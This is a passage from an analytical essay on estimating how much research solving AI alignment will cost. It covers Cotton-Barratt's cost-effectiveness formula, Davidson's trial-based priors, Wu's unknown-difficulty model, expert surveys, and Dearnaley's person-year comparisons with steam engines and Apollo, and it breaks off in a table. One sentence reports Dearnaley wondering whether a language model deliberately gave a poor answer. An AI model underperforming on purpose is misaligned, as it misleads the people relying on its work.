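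The derivation assumes that other funders won't react. Extra work might attract them by showing that the problem is promising, or put them off by using up the best opportunities. The derivation also leaves out the money that other funders save, and can use elsewhere, when the field reaches a solution early. For a problem with even odds at 100 times past effort, this saving is worth about 9 cents per extra dollar if funding growth and interest are both 3% and the other funders' alternatives are 80% as good. Cotton-Barratt expected the modelling assumptions to introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three in most cases.

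A funder who pays for all the research has a different choice, between spending a dollar on research now and investing it for a year at interest rate i. It's worth continuing until total spending reaches

p × B / (i × ln(y/z)).

A value of 1/15 for p/ln(y/z) corresponds to roughly even odds of a solution by the time total effort has grown a thousandfold. With that value and 3% interest, the funder should stop once total spending reaches about twice the annual benefit of a solution.

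### Fusion and ageing

Cotton-Barratt invited readers to try the method in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, where a Fermi estimate is a rough calculation meant to get the order of magnitude right. His main example was nuclear fusion. A quick search suggested current spending of $1.5 billion a year, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He guessed that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy, and gave an even chance of success by 100 times past effort. The result was

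(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ 22,

or $22 of benefit to society for each extra dollar. He concluded that the world might be spending far too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile.

He also tried a harder case, stopping most of the ageing processes in cells. He assumed that about 100 million people die each year and that success would give a quarter of them ten more years. He therefore estimated the benefit at 250 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. He put spending on relevant research at $1 billion a year, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

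To choose the multiple, he estimated how much effort would give a 20% chance of success. Ten times the past effort seemed too little and 10,000 times seemed more than enough, so he "split the difference" at 300 times, close to the log-scale midpoint of about 316. His inputs imply a cost of $114 per QALY, and the table shows the effect of changing one of them.

| Change to the ageing estimate | Cost per QALY |
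|---|---|
| None | $114 |
| Multiple of 10 instead of 300 | $46 |
| Multiple of 10,000 instead of 300 | $184 |
| Annual research of $100 million instead of $1 billion | $11 |
| Annual research of $10 billion instead of $1 billion | $1,141 |
| Annual benefit of 25 million QALYs instead of 250 million | $1,141 |

The multiple, which he found the hardest input to guess, matters least. His range for it spans a factor of 1,000, but moving from one end to the other changes the answer only fourfold, because the formula uses the multiple's logarithm. For example, raising the multiple from 10 to 1,000 makes extra work one third as valuable. By contrast, an error of a factor of ten in p, B or R makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

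Cotton-Barratt didn't put much trust in the ageing figures. His earlier estimates for the same problem, made for a conference talk, had been better by a couple of orders of magnitude. He supposed he had been in a more optimistic mood. Most of the gap must have come from inputs other than the multiple, or from a different method of calculation. Even if y were barely larger than z, the corrected formula would give $20 per QALY with his other inputs, less than a sixfold improvement.

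In another example from the discussion, on persuading rich countries to accept far more immigrants, the multiple comes from imagining a budget big enough to give a significant chance of success. The proposed budget was $1,000 a year for each of the roughly two billion people in the rich world, which is 400 times a guess of $5 billion for current effort. Both figures are annual, so their ratio only gives y/z if the larger budget lasts about as long as the effort so far.

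### Illustrative answers for alignment

Applying the first step to alignment requires only a multiple and a probability. The four answers below are invented, as is the assumption that the field has spent $1 billion so far.

| Invented answer | Chance of success by $10 billion | Added chance from raising the total from $5 billion to $6 billion | Median total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by 10 times past effort | 50% | 4.0 points | $10 billion |
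| 50% by 100 times | 25% | 2.0 points | $100 billion |
| 50% by 1,000 times | 17% | 1.3 points | $1 trillion |
| 20% by 1,000 times | 7% | 0.5 points | above $1 trillion, or no solution |

The first and third answers differ by only a factor of three on the benefit of an extra billion dollars, but by a factor of a hundred on the median cost. The logarithm therefore helps a funder deciding whether to add to a budget, but not someone estimating the total cost of alignment, because any error in the multiple carries directly into that estimate. None of the answers determines the mean cost, because they leave much of the probability unallocated.

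These dollar figures all scale with the assumed $1 billion. An analyst who counted some product development as alignment research might start from $5 billion, and the same answers would imply costs five times as high. Cotton-Barratt recommends that R include unpaid work and part of any research that helps incidentally, measured by how much dedicated research it is worth. He also suggests adjusting for talent, since doubling a field's budget doesn't double the number of equally good people in it.

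The second step, putting a value on extra work, is much less useful for alignment. Suppose the field spends $500 million a year, again an invented figure, and has an even chance of success at 100 times past effort. If a solution is worth $1 trillion a year, each extra dollar yields $217. If it is worth $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, each extra dollar yields almost $22,000. Someone who also counts future generations might use a value a thousand times higher and get $22 million. Using the most pessimistic answer in the table would divide each result by about four, which makes little difference to numbers this large. Alignment research would rank above fusion under any of the answers, mainly because of the value chosen for B.

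One reader of Cotton-Barratt's post raised this problem for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a comparably lasting catastrophe, and pointed out that B could be close to infinite. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was using the framework to choose between ways of reducing those risks, and that comparing them with other goods would need extra tools. B matters less in that choice. If two research programmes would produce the same solution, B cancels out, and the funder can compare their chances of success and how much others already spend on them.

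The formula also assumes that the world loses B for each year it waits, as it would with fusion. For alignment, the greater loss may come from having no solution when someone builds a dangerous system. A solution two years before that date may be worth hardly more than one a month before, and one a month late may be worth nothing. A funder who accepts this should estimate how much the chance of success before the deadline rises with extra money, as in the third column of the table. Cotton-Barratt limited the simple version to problems that people could plausibly solve in the next decade or two, even if that is unlikely.

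### Asking experts for a whole distribution

One probability and one multiple can't show whether a person's beliefs fit the log-uniform shape. Formal expert elicitation usually collects several points on the distribution from each person. AI Impacts does this for dates in its surveys of AI researchers. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents received three fixed years and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each one, while others received three fixed probabilities and gave the years.

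The equivalent questions about alignment would be "What is the chance that $10 billion is enough?" and "At what total cost would the chance reach 50%?" Three answers from each expert would let an analyst see whether the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude or concentrated around one of them. Asking some experts in one format and some in the other would show how much the answers depend on the wording.

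That dependence can be very large. The fourth AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2042, but the year was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Questions about "solving alignment" and about "making every AI system safe to use" might produce a similar gap in cost.

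A list of possible answers can also affect the result through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If a form offers costs from $1 million to $1 billion, a respondent with no firm opinion might choose the middle of the log scale, about $32 million. If it offers $1 billion to $1 trillion, the same respondent might choose about $32 billion. Cotton-Barratt set his own range for the ageing problem, but his answer also depended on it. If his upper limit had been a million times past effort instead of 10,000 times, the midpoint would have been about 3,000 times past effort. The value of extra research would have fallen by less than a third, while the effort needed for a 20% chance would have risen tenfold.

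Experts can also be overconfident, giving ranges that contain the true value less often than they claim. Suppose an expert's distribution for the cost of alignment is lognormal, with a 90% range from $10 billion to $1 trillion, but the expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. A corrected 90% range with the same median would run from about $360 million to $27 trillion, and the chance that $10 billion is enough would rise from 5% to 25%. Nobody can measure this overconfidence directly for alignment, because there is only one total cost and it is still unknown. An analyst could instead test the same experts on research projects whose final cost is already on record.

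Experts also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. How an analyst combines such answers affects the result. Suppose one alignment expert gives an even chance of success by ten times past effort, and another gives an even chance by 1,000 times. The midpoint of their multiples on a log scale is 100, which implies a 25% chance of success by ten times past effort. Averaging their chances for that level of effort gives 33%. Averaging the chances keeps more of the experts' disagreement and is the more natural choice for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe.

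Experts could compare outcomes with and without extra effort, as they did in a large elicitation on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in rounds and can revise its judgements after seeing the group's. It involved 272 experts, 125 of whom listed AI pursuing its own goals as an area of expertise. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they judged 24 risks under two scenarios, one with no additional action and one with reasonable, cost-effective measures. They gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe to 18 risks in the first scenario and five in the second.

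These answers suggest that the experts expect intervention to help a great deal, but we can't estimate a return on spending from them because neither scenario specified a budget. A study of alignment could ask for the chance of success by a given year if total research spending were, say, $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. The results would depend partly on which experts were asked. Only nine of the Delphi participants worked for frontier AI companies, and AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at those companies because they now publish less at the venues it samples from. Such researchers may know more about what alignment work costs, though they may also have a stake in the answer.

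Asking AI models would be much cheaper. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word, and asked each model for a probability and a 90% interval. The final analysis covered 241 models. The 10% in the title is also the median answer from human researchers in the December 2024 survey. The agreement may only reflect what the models learned from published surveys, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 independent opinions.

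### What researchers say about alignment's difficulty

AI Impacts's 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also asked researchers directly how hard alignment is. It presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may carry out its instructions to the letter and produce results nobody intended. Respondents then compared this problem with others in AI. 57% rated it as harder (36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder"). A majority also called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents didn't generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

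These answers are ordinal. They rank alignment's difficulty against that of other problems without measuring the difference, so they can't be converted into a cost. One researcher might answer "harder" because they believe a typical AI problem takes 100 person-years and alignment would take 200. Another might believe the typical problem takes 10,000 and alignment would take a million. Both give the same answer, though their estimates for alignment differ by a factor of 5,000. A third might mean that alignment needs a rare insight, which could come from a small team at little expense.

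Even if everyone agreed on what a typical AI problem costs, "harder" would only rule out lower figures for alignment, and the distribution above that point could have any shape. The comparison also covers only one argument, about machines following instructions too literally. A method that solved that problem might still not meet Carlsmith's standard of safely using superintelligent agents. A follow-up question could ask what multiple of today's total effort would give an even chance of success, which is the multiple Cotton-Barratt's formula needs.

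## Priors built from a chance of success per unit of research

An analyst can estimate how likely each unit of research is to solve alignment, rather than guess the total cost directly. The analyst treats every unit as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimate of that chance as trials fail. From this, the analyst can calculate a distribution over the total cost.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a model of this kind for Open Philanthropy to forecast the arrival of AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He did not estimate the research cost of solving alignment, and extending his method to do so requires different inputs.

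### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. For a project that has failed in all of its n trials, the same assumptions give the next trial a chance of success of

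1 / (n + 2).

An analyst would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the share of successes. Davidson calls these additions virtual observations.

AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

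Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. For alignment, if each trial is one person-year of research, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first researcher solves the problem in the first year.

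### Davidson's inputs and results

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating but lets the analyst choose where to start. The main input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If this is 1/N, and v is the number of virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v).

A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. The estimate drops to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1,100 too large and the drop to 1/110 too small, and prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

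He sets the first-trial probability from reference classes, treating each calendar year as a trial. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Since the list includes only successes, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. AI Impacts's data on mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, but he considers conjectures the least informative class. He settles on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

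The analyst also has to decide when to start counting failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. A later start excludes more failures, which matters much only if the first-trial probability is relatively high. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% if the first-trial probability is 1/50, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if it is 1/300.

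The remaining choice is what counts as a trial. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming none by the end of 2020.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the computing used for the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

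The lower rows give higher chances because those inputs were growing unusually fast. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so more trials fit into each year. He averaged several versions of the model, gave a 10% initial probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

These figures deliberately ignore what AI systems could already do. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much research people had done and that AGI hadn't arrived. He concluded that past failure can't justify a chance much below 5%. Anyone with a lower estimate must have expected, before the work began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The same problem arises for alignment, because a short record of failure changes a pessimistic prior very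 little.

### The implied distribution over total research

To get from the chance per trial to the total cost, multiply the chances of failure. With one virtual success, the first trial fails with probability (N − 1)/N, the second with probability N/(N + 1), and so on. Almost everything cancels, leaving

P(D > n) = m / (m + n), where m = N − 1.

At n = m this equals one half, so m is the median number of trials. For other values of v, and a small first-trial probability, the result is close to

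P(D > z) = (s / (s + z))^v,

where s is about v × N. Statisticians call this the Lomax distribution. It is a Pareto distribution shifted so that it starts at zero, with v in the role of α. After z units of failed research, the next unit has a chance of v/(s + z), compared with α/z in the Pareto model. The two differ greatly while z is small and become almost the same once z is much larger than s. When v is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

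In an appendix to the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson objects to how the pure Pareto model treats the early period of a project. Because the prior is scale-free, after one year of failure it gives the next year the same chance of success as it gives the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. He finds this unreasonable because people know from the start that ambitious research is slow. He accepts the model far into the tail, where the failures outweigh people's initial beliefs.

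He recommends a log-uniform prior only for someone with good reason to name an upper limit. The trial model works poorly with such limits. Suppose an analyst is sure that 10^20 computing operations are too few to develop AGI and 90% confident that 10^40 are enough. If each tenfold increase is a trial and v is 1, the model puts more than half the probability in the first three of the twenty orders of magnitude. Nobody has a well-founded upper limit for alignment, which favours the trial model, but anyone using it must still supply a median.

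The trial model also assumes more knowledge than it seems to. With v = 1, 90% of the probability lies between m/19 and 19m, and 52% lies between m/√10 and √10m, a tenfold range around the median. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb for an analyst who doesn't know the order of magnitude allowed at most 30% in a tenfold range.

This is related to Davidson's reason for not using single researcher-years as trials. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, a model with such trials concentrates the probability in a few decades, and he didn't think his isolated observer could identify those decades. Even after 1,000 years of growing effort and failure, the model would give the next year as high a chance of success as before.

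He prefers to treat each 1% increase in total research as a trial, on the assumption that every such increase brings a similar amount of progress. The number of trials then grows with the logarithm of total research. If counting starts at z₀ and v is 1,

P(D > z) = M / (M + ln(z/z₀)), where M = ln(median/z₀).

This tail is thicker than that of any Pareto distribution. In Davidson's figures for AGI, a first-trial probability of 1/300 with calendar years as trials gives a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years, or 12% if v is 0.5. With 1% increases as trials, the chance is 51% if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant.

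### An alignment example in researcher-years

Suppose that the field has spent 5,000 researcher-years on alignment without solving it, and that before any of this work an analyst would have given even odds that 50,000 would be enough. Both numbers are invented. For the version with 1% increases, suppose also that counting starts after the first 100 researcher-years. The table shows the chance of success by various totals, given that the first 5,000 researcher-years didn't succeed. The last two rows are for comparison and don't use the analyst's median.

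| Model | By 10,000 | By 50,000 | By 500,000 | By 5 million | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher-year a trial, v = 1 | 8% | 45% | 90% | 99% | 60,000 |
| Each researcher-year a trial, v = 0.5 | 10% | 43% | 80% | 93% | 70,000 |
| Each 1% increase a trial, v = 1 | 6% | 19% | 31% | 41% | 125 million |
| Equal initial weight on the first and third rows | 8% | 34% | 66% | 75% | 120,000 |
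| Pareto, α = 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| Log-uniform, 5,000 to 5 million | 10% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 158,000 |

The priors in the first and third rows have the same median and were updated on the same failures, but their updated medians differ by a factor of about 2,000. At $500,000 per researcher-year, those medians are $30 billion and $62.5 trillion. Under the first prior, 5,000 researcher-years had only a 9% chance of being enough, so failure was likely. Under the third, they had a 39% chance, because 5,000 is most of the way from 100 to 50,000 on a log scale.

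The start date hardly affected Davidson's central forecast, but it strongly affects the median in the third row, which falls from 125 million researcher-years to 1.25 million if counting begins at 1,000 researcher-years instead of 100. The chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years rises only from 6% to 11%. Like Cotton-Barratt's shortcut, the trial model is therefore more useful for judging the next stretch of research than for estimating the total.

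Davidson thinks an analyst who is unsure which version is right should give weight to several and update the weights on the failures. In the fourth row, the weight on the version that uses single researcher-years rises from 50% to 60%, because failure was more likely under that version. The resulting chances are close to the log-uniform ones up to 500,000 researcher-years, but a quarter of the probability lies above 5 million, where the log-uniform prior has none.

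All of these versions make early success too likely if alignment has several parts that researchers must all solve. When Davidson modeled AGI as several independent parts and held the chance of success within 100 years fixed, the chances were lower at first and higher later, and after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simple model's. But if the analyst knows that three independent parts are each still unsolved after 64 years, the 20% chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule falls to 0.8%. Davidson considers full independence an aggressive assumption, since solving some parts easily should make people more hopeful about the rest.

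### A success rate of zero

The Jeffreys prior, a well-known alternative to Laplace's rule, gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 1. It corresponds to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. In an online discussion about alignment, one commenter used it to argue that if people have failed to solve a problem for T years, the mean forecast should be about 2T years. Davidson gives a similar rule of thumb: if something has lasted Y years, it will last about another 2Y years if v is 0.5, compared with another Y years under Laplace's rule.

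The figure of 2T is one divided by the estimated chance of success per year. The mean wait is longer than this because the success rate might be extremely low, and it is infinite under both the Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule. The median wait is about another 3T years under the Jeffreys prior and about another T years under Laplace's rule.

The commenter was replying to someone who thought that people notice nearly all problems with AI systems either within minutes or never, so a slower transition to advanced AI would add little safety. The Jeffreys prior has no such gap between fast and slow. The other participant answered that a realistic prior should give some probability to a success rate of exactly zero. A coin that lands heads 50 times in a row is more likely to have two heads than to have a tiny but real chance of landing tails. Even someone who started with only a 1% chance that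 the coin was two-headed, and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, would raise that to 34% after those 50 flips.

The first commenter accepted the lump of probability at zero but denied that it settled the dispute. The lump implies that people will never notice some problems, however long they look, but not that they notice the others quickly. The Romans, for example, knew nothing about how malaria spreads, but over time they connected it with "bad air". The same objection applies to research costs, because a lump at zero doesn't determine how the rest of the probability is spread.

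The probability of a zero success rate grows as research fails, like the probability of "never" in the log-uniform model. The table shows how fast it grows, using the first row of the alignment example and an initial probability of 20%.

| Failed researcher-years | Probability that the rate is zero | Chance that the next 50,000 succeed, without the lump | The same, with the lump |
|---|---|---|---|
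| 0 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 48% | 37% |
| 50,000 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 500,000 | 73% | 8% | 2% |

After the first 5,000 failures, the lump of probability on a success rate of zero has barely grown, since failure was likely even if the problem was solvable. After 150,000 failures, the success rate is more likely than not to be zero, so the median cost no longer exists. The lump grows fastest for people who expected a quick solution. In Davidson's model, a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible rises to 23% by 2020 if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% if it is 1/10. He takes jumps of this size as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

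### Bad approaches and hard problems

A success rate of zero can mean that no solution exists, or only that people are trying the wrong approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Wu (2026) models a solver who can't tell whether they are failing because their approach is bad or because the problem is hard.

The solver has a fixed amount of effort to divide among approaches at each moment, and can invent a new approach at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed approach never succeeds. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds at a higher rate if the problem is easy. The solver wants to succeed as soon as possible and observes only whether it has succeeded.

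When the solver knows the difficulty, the best policy is to put a fixed amount of effort into each approach, then abandon it for good and invent another. When the difficulty is unknown, Wu proves that the solver should go back to abandoned approaches. The solver works on a new approach until it has received as much effort as each of the old ones, then divides effort equally among all of them for a while before inventing the next. The more approaches there are, the more effort each must receive before the solver invents another.

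In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem as on a hard one. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, returns to both until 2.25, and then starts a third. When the solver leaves the first approach, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41%. After the second has failed for equally long, that chance rises to 43%, because the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 60% to 69%. Failure on a hard problem is weaker evidence that an approach is invalid. A hard problem also makes a new approach less attractive, and inventing one takes resources.

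Continued failure can eventually make the problem look less hard. If the solver in this example never invented a third approach and put 5 units of effort into each of the two, the chance that the problem is hard would drop back to 51%. By then both approaches are almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach provides no evidence about difficulty.

For this reason, the solver never stops inventing approaches as long as hard problems are solvable at all, even if it would have refused to start on a problem known to be hard. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops. Putting some prior probability on a success rate of exactly zero can therefore lead to a different policy from putting it on a very low rate, although the two rates are almost indistinguishable over any short period.

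Wu doesn't discuss alignment, but the model suggests that the number of failed researcher-years isn't enough to judge how hard the problem is. With the same numbers, 4 units of failed effort on a single approach leave the chance of a hard problem at 51%. If the solver spreads those 4 units evenly over four approaches, the chance rises to 83%. An analyst updating a prior on how much research alignment will take would need to know how many distinct ideas researchers have tried, and how thoroughly. If most of the work so far has gone into variations on a few ideas, its failure is weak evidence that D is large.

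More money for the same ideas also has a limited effect, because if all of a field's current approaches are flawed, no amount of further work on them will succeed. The chance of this is the probability that the prior places on a zero chance of success per unit of research, and a new idea could reduce it.

Some of Wu's assumptions fit alignment poorly. He assumes that approaches are equally promising at the start and differ only in whether they are valid, whereas alignment researchers have strong opinions about which ideas are better. Real approaches may also share an assumption and fail together, so we would learn less about difficulty from trying many of them than the 83% implies. His solver also learns nothing from partial results, which are most of what alignment research has produced so far.

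Wu also considers an investor who can't observe which approaches an entrepreneur is pursuing and can reward only success. The entrepreneur pays the full cost of inventing new approaches but receives only part of the benefit, and so stays with each approach too long and tries too few. If the same is true of alignment researchers and their funders, solving alignment will take more researcher-years than under the best policy, and a distribution for D should allow for the extra time.

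## Estimates from past projects, in person-years

A prior over the work required to solve alignment needs at least one figure to set its scale, such as the assumed median of 50,000 researcher-years in the trial-model example. Past projects are one source of such figures. An analyst who thinks alignment resembles an earlier project can start from the amount of work that project took.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

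In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted a graph on Twitter showing a range of views on how hard alignment is. Its horizontal axis has five labels in order of difficulty: "Trivial", "Steam Engine", "Apollo", "P vs NP" and "Impossible". Apollo was the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P vs NP is the open mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The curve for Anthropic peaks between Steam Engine and Apollo and has a smaller peak near Impossible.

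*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) describes Olah's reading of the graph. On that reading, research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with harder and harder scenarios, so people should support any work that reduces the risk in some of these scenarios and would not otherwise happen. This is close to the threshold model. As research accumulates, it covers more of the axis from the left, and the share of the area under the curve covered so far corresponds to F(z).

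The best use of effort depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, Martin expects misuse and careless developers to be the main dangers. If it is moderately hard, additional alignment research is most valuable. If it is extremely hard, decades of intense research may not be enough, and he would use experiments to demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping.

The axis has no units, and Martin treats it as an informal measure of overall difficulty. He proposes his own ten-level scale, with each level defined by the technique that would be enough to align AI. At level 2 developers can rely on training with human ratings, while at level 9 they have to abandon the current approach to building AI. He expects a big jump in difficulty where overseers must inspect a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and another where experiments become too dangerous and researchers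 have to rely on theory. The levels are only ranked, so assigning a probability to each one does not give a distribution over cost.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses Olah's labels in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to explain why he still worries. His view is close to the company's curve. He takes Trivial and Steam Engine to describe a world in which developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He expects them to manage that, but sees little evidence against Apollo. Over two years he lowered his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text is enough to make a system misaligned, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He had always considered this the least likely of three dangers. He worries most about training systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world, which developers had done little of when he wrote.

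In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens thinks even that level of difficulty could be fatal. In 1769 the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Steam engineers could learn from such accidents, but the builders of a superintelligent system might not get a second attempt. Commenters replied that Olah's axis should already include this kind of difficulty. One suggested that the axis could measure person-hours, so that "Steam Engine" would mean as much total effort as the steam engine took, whatever the work involved. Another took the label to mean that methods like today's will keep working up to superintelligence.

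### Steam engines, rockets and a mathematical problem

Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives estimates in person-years for the labels. He got most of them from language models and presents them as rough Fermi estimates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced the figures in this table.

| Project | Work | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Early inventors (safety share only) | 1700–1820 | 100–300 |
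| | Thermodynamics | 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| | Materials testing, safety valves, codes | 1850–1900 | 2,000–8,000 |
| | Boiler inspectors | 1855–1900 | 10,000–20,000 |
| | **Stated total** | 1700–1900 | **15,000–30,000** |
| Rocketry through Apollo | Early pioneers and theory | 1903–1945 | 250–350 |
| | German V-2 programme | 1936–1945 | 3,000–5,250 |
| | American work after the war | 1945–1960 | 86,000–113,000 |
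| | NASA's Mercury, Gemini and Apollo | 1958–1972 | 3.2–3.6 million |
| | **Stated total** | 1903–1972 | **3.3–3.7 million** |

For steam engines, Dearnaley counts only people who worked mainly on safety. Early engines worked quite well but often exploded, so he can separate the safety work from the rest. He stops counting at about 1900, when engines and steam vehicles had become reasonably safe.

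The steam rows add up to 12,600–29,500 person-years, so the stated total rounds the lower end up. The row for inspectors is less reliable, because its note gives 500–1,500 inspectors over 45 years, or 22,500–67,500 person-years, while the table gives 10,000–20,000. The figures are closer if the number of inspectors grew steadily from almost nothing to 500–1,500 by the end.

Inspectors account for at least two thirds of the total for steam engine safety, and they mostly applied rules that others had worked out. Excluding them, the estimate is 2,600–9,500 person-years. That range is appropriate if D covers only research, but the inspectors should be included if D also covers the work of applying a solution to every system.

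For rockets, Dearnaley found it hard to separate safety from the engineering needed to reach the Moon at all, so he counts all the work that led to Apollo. This includes foreign work that the Americans drew on, but not the independent Soviet programme. NASA's programmes make up about 97% of the total.

Nobody has solved P vs NP, so the total work it will take is unknown. Claude estimated that mathematicians have spent 3,000–6,000 person-years on it since Stephen Cook posed the question 55 years ago, depending on how much related work counts. They have proved that three general approaches can't succeed, and some hope they have found a better one. Dearnaley guessed, "very arbitrarily", how much of the work is done and arrived at a total of 6,000–60,000 person-years, which corresponds to between 10% and 50% being done.

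P vs NP is further right than Apollo on Olah's scale, but it would take roughly a hundredth of the work. Dearnaley concludes that past Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which is hard to get by adding money and people. Very few people are able and willing to work on P vs NP, so the 60,000 person-years of work might take centuries.

Relabelling the axis of Olah's graph therefore doesn't turn a curve on it into a distribution over D. Someone who puts 20% on P vs NP may be predicting a moderate number of person-years but a very long wait. In the terms used earlier for serial work, this belief lowers the chance that T falls before the deadline but may hardly affect the chance that D falls within the budget.

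### Alignment work to date

Dearnaley counts alignment work from 2001, when Yudkowsky published an early proposal for making AI friendly. For the size of the field, he relies mainly on a 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese, which estimates that about 1,100 people are employed full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research.

Dearnaley wanted a count that also included academics, independent researchers and anyone spending more than a quarter of their time on safety, counted in proportion to that time. He asked Claude and ChatGPT to adjust McAleese's figures, sometimes by doing further research.

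| Model and method | Person-years of alignment and safety work |
|---|---|
| Claude, McAleese's strict definition | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT, broader definition, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude, broader definition, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude, with further research, first attempt | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude, with further research, second attempt | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT, with further research, first attempt | 9,000–23,000 |
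| ChatGPT, with further research, second attempt | 12,000–26,000 |

The models' estimates differed mainly in how far they scaled up McAleese's count. Dearnaley found no clear reason for this, and considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a poor answer. He added 100–1,200 person-years for theory about how language models learn, which he compared to thermodynamics. He combined the lowest and highest figures into a range of about 3,600–27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean (the midpoint on a log scale) of about 10,000.

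That midpoint depends only on the two most extreme answers, but averaging the midpoints of all six broader estimates on a log scale gives a fairly close figure, about 8,800. The lower end of the range is harder to defend, because three of the broader estimates start below the strict estimate's minimum of 5,000. The broader definition includes everyone in the strict one, so its total can't be smaller.

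The field's growth provides another check. If a field has always grown by 20% a year, the rate Dearnaley takes from McAleese, the work done so far equals about six years of work at its current size. That gives 6,600 person-years for McAleese's 1,100 people and 3,600 for the 600 technical researchers. A total of 27,000 would require the equivalent of 4,500 full-time people today, about four times as many as McAleese counted. Part-time contributors at companies and universities might make up some of that difference, but probably not all.

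### The implied total

To judge how hard alignment is, Dearnaley asks where steam engine safety and rocketry stood after a similar amount of work.

| Person-years | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
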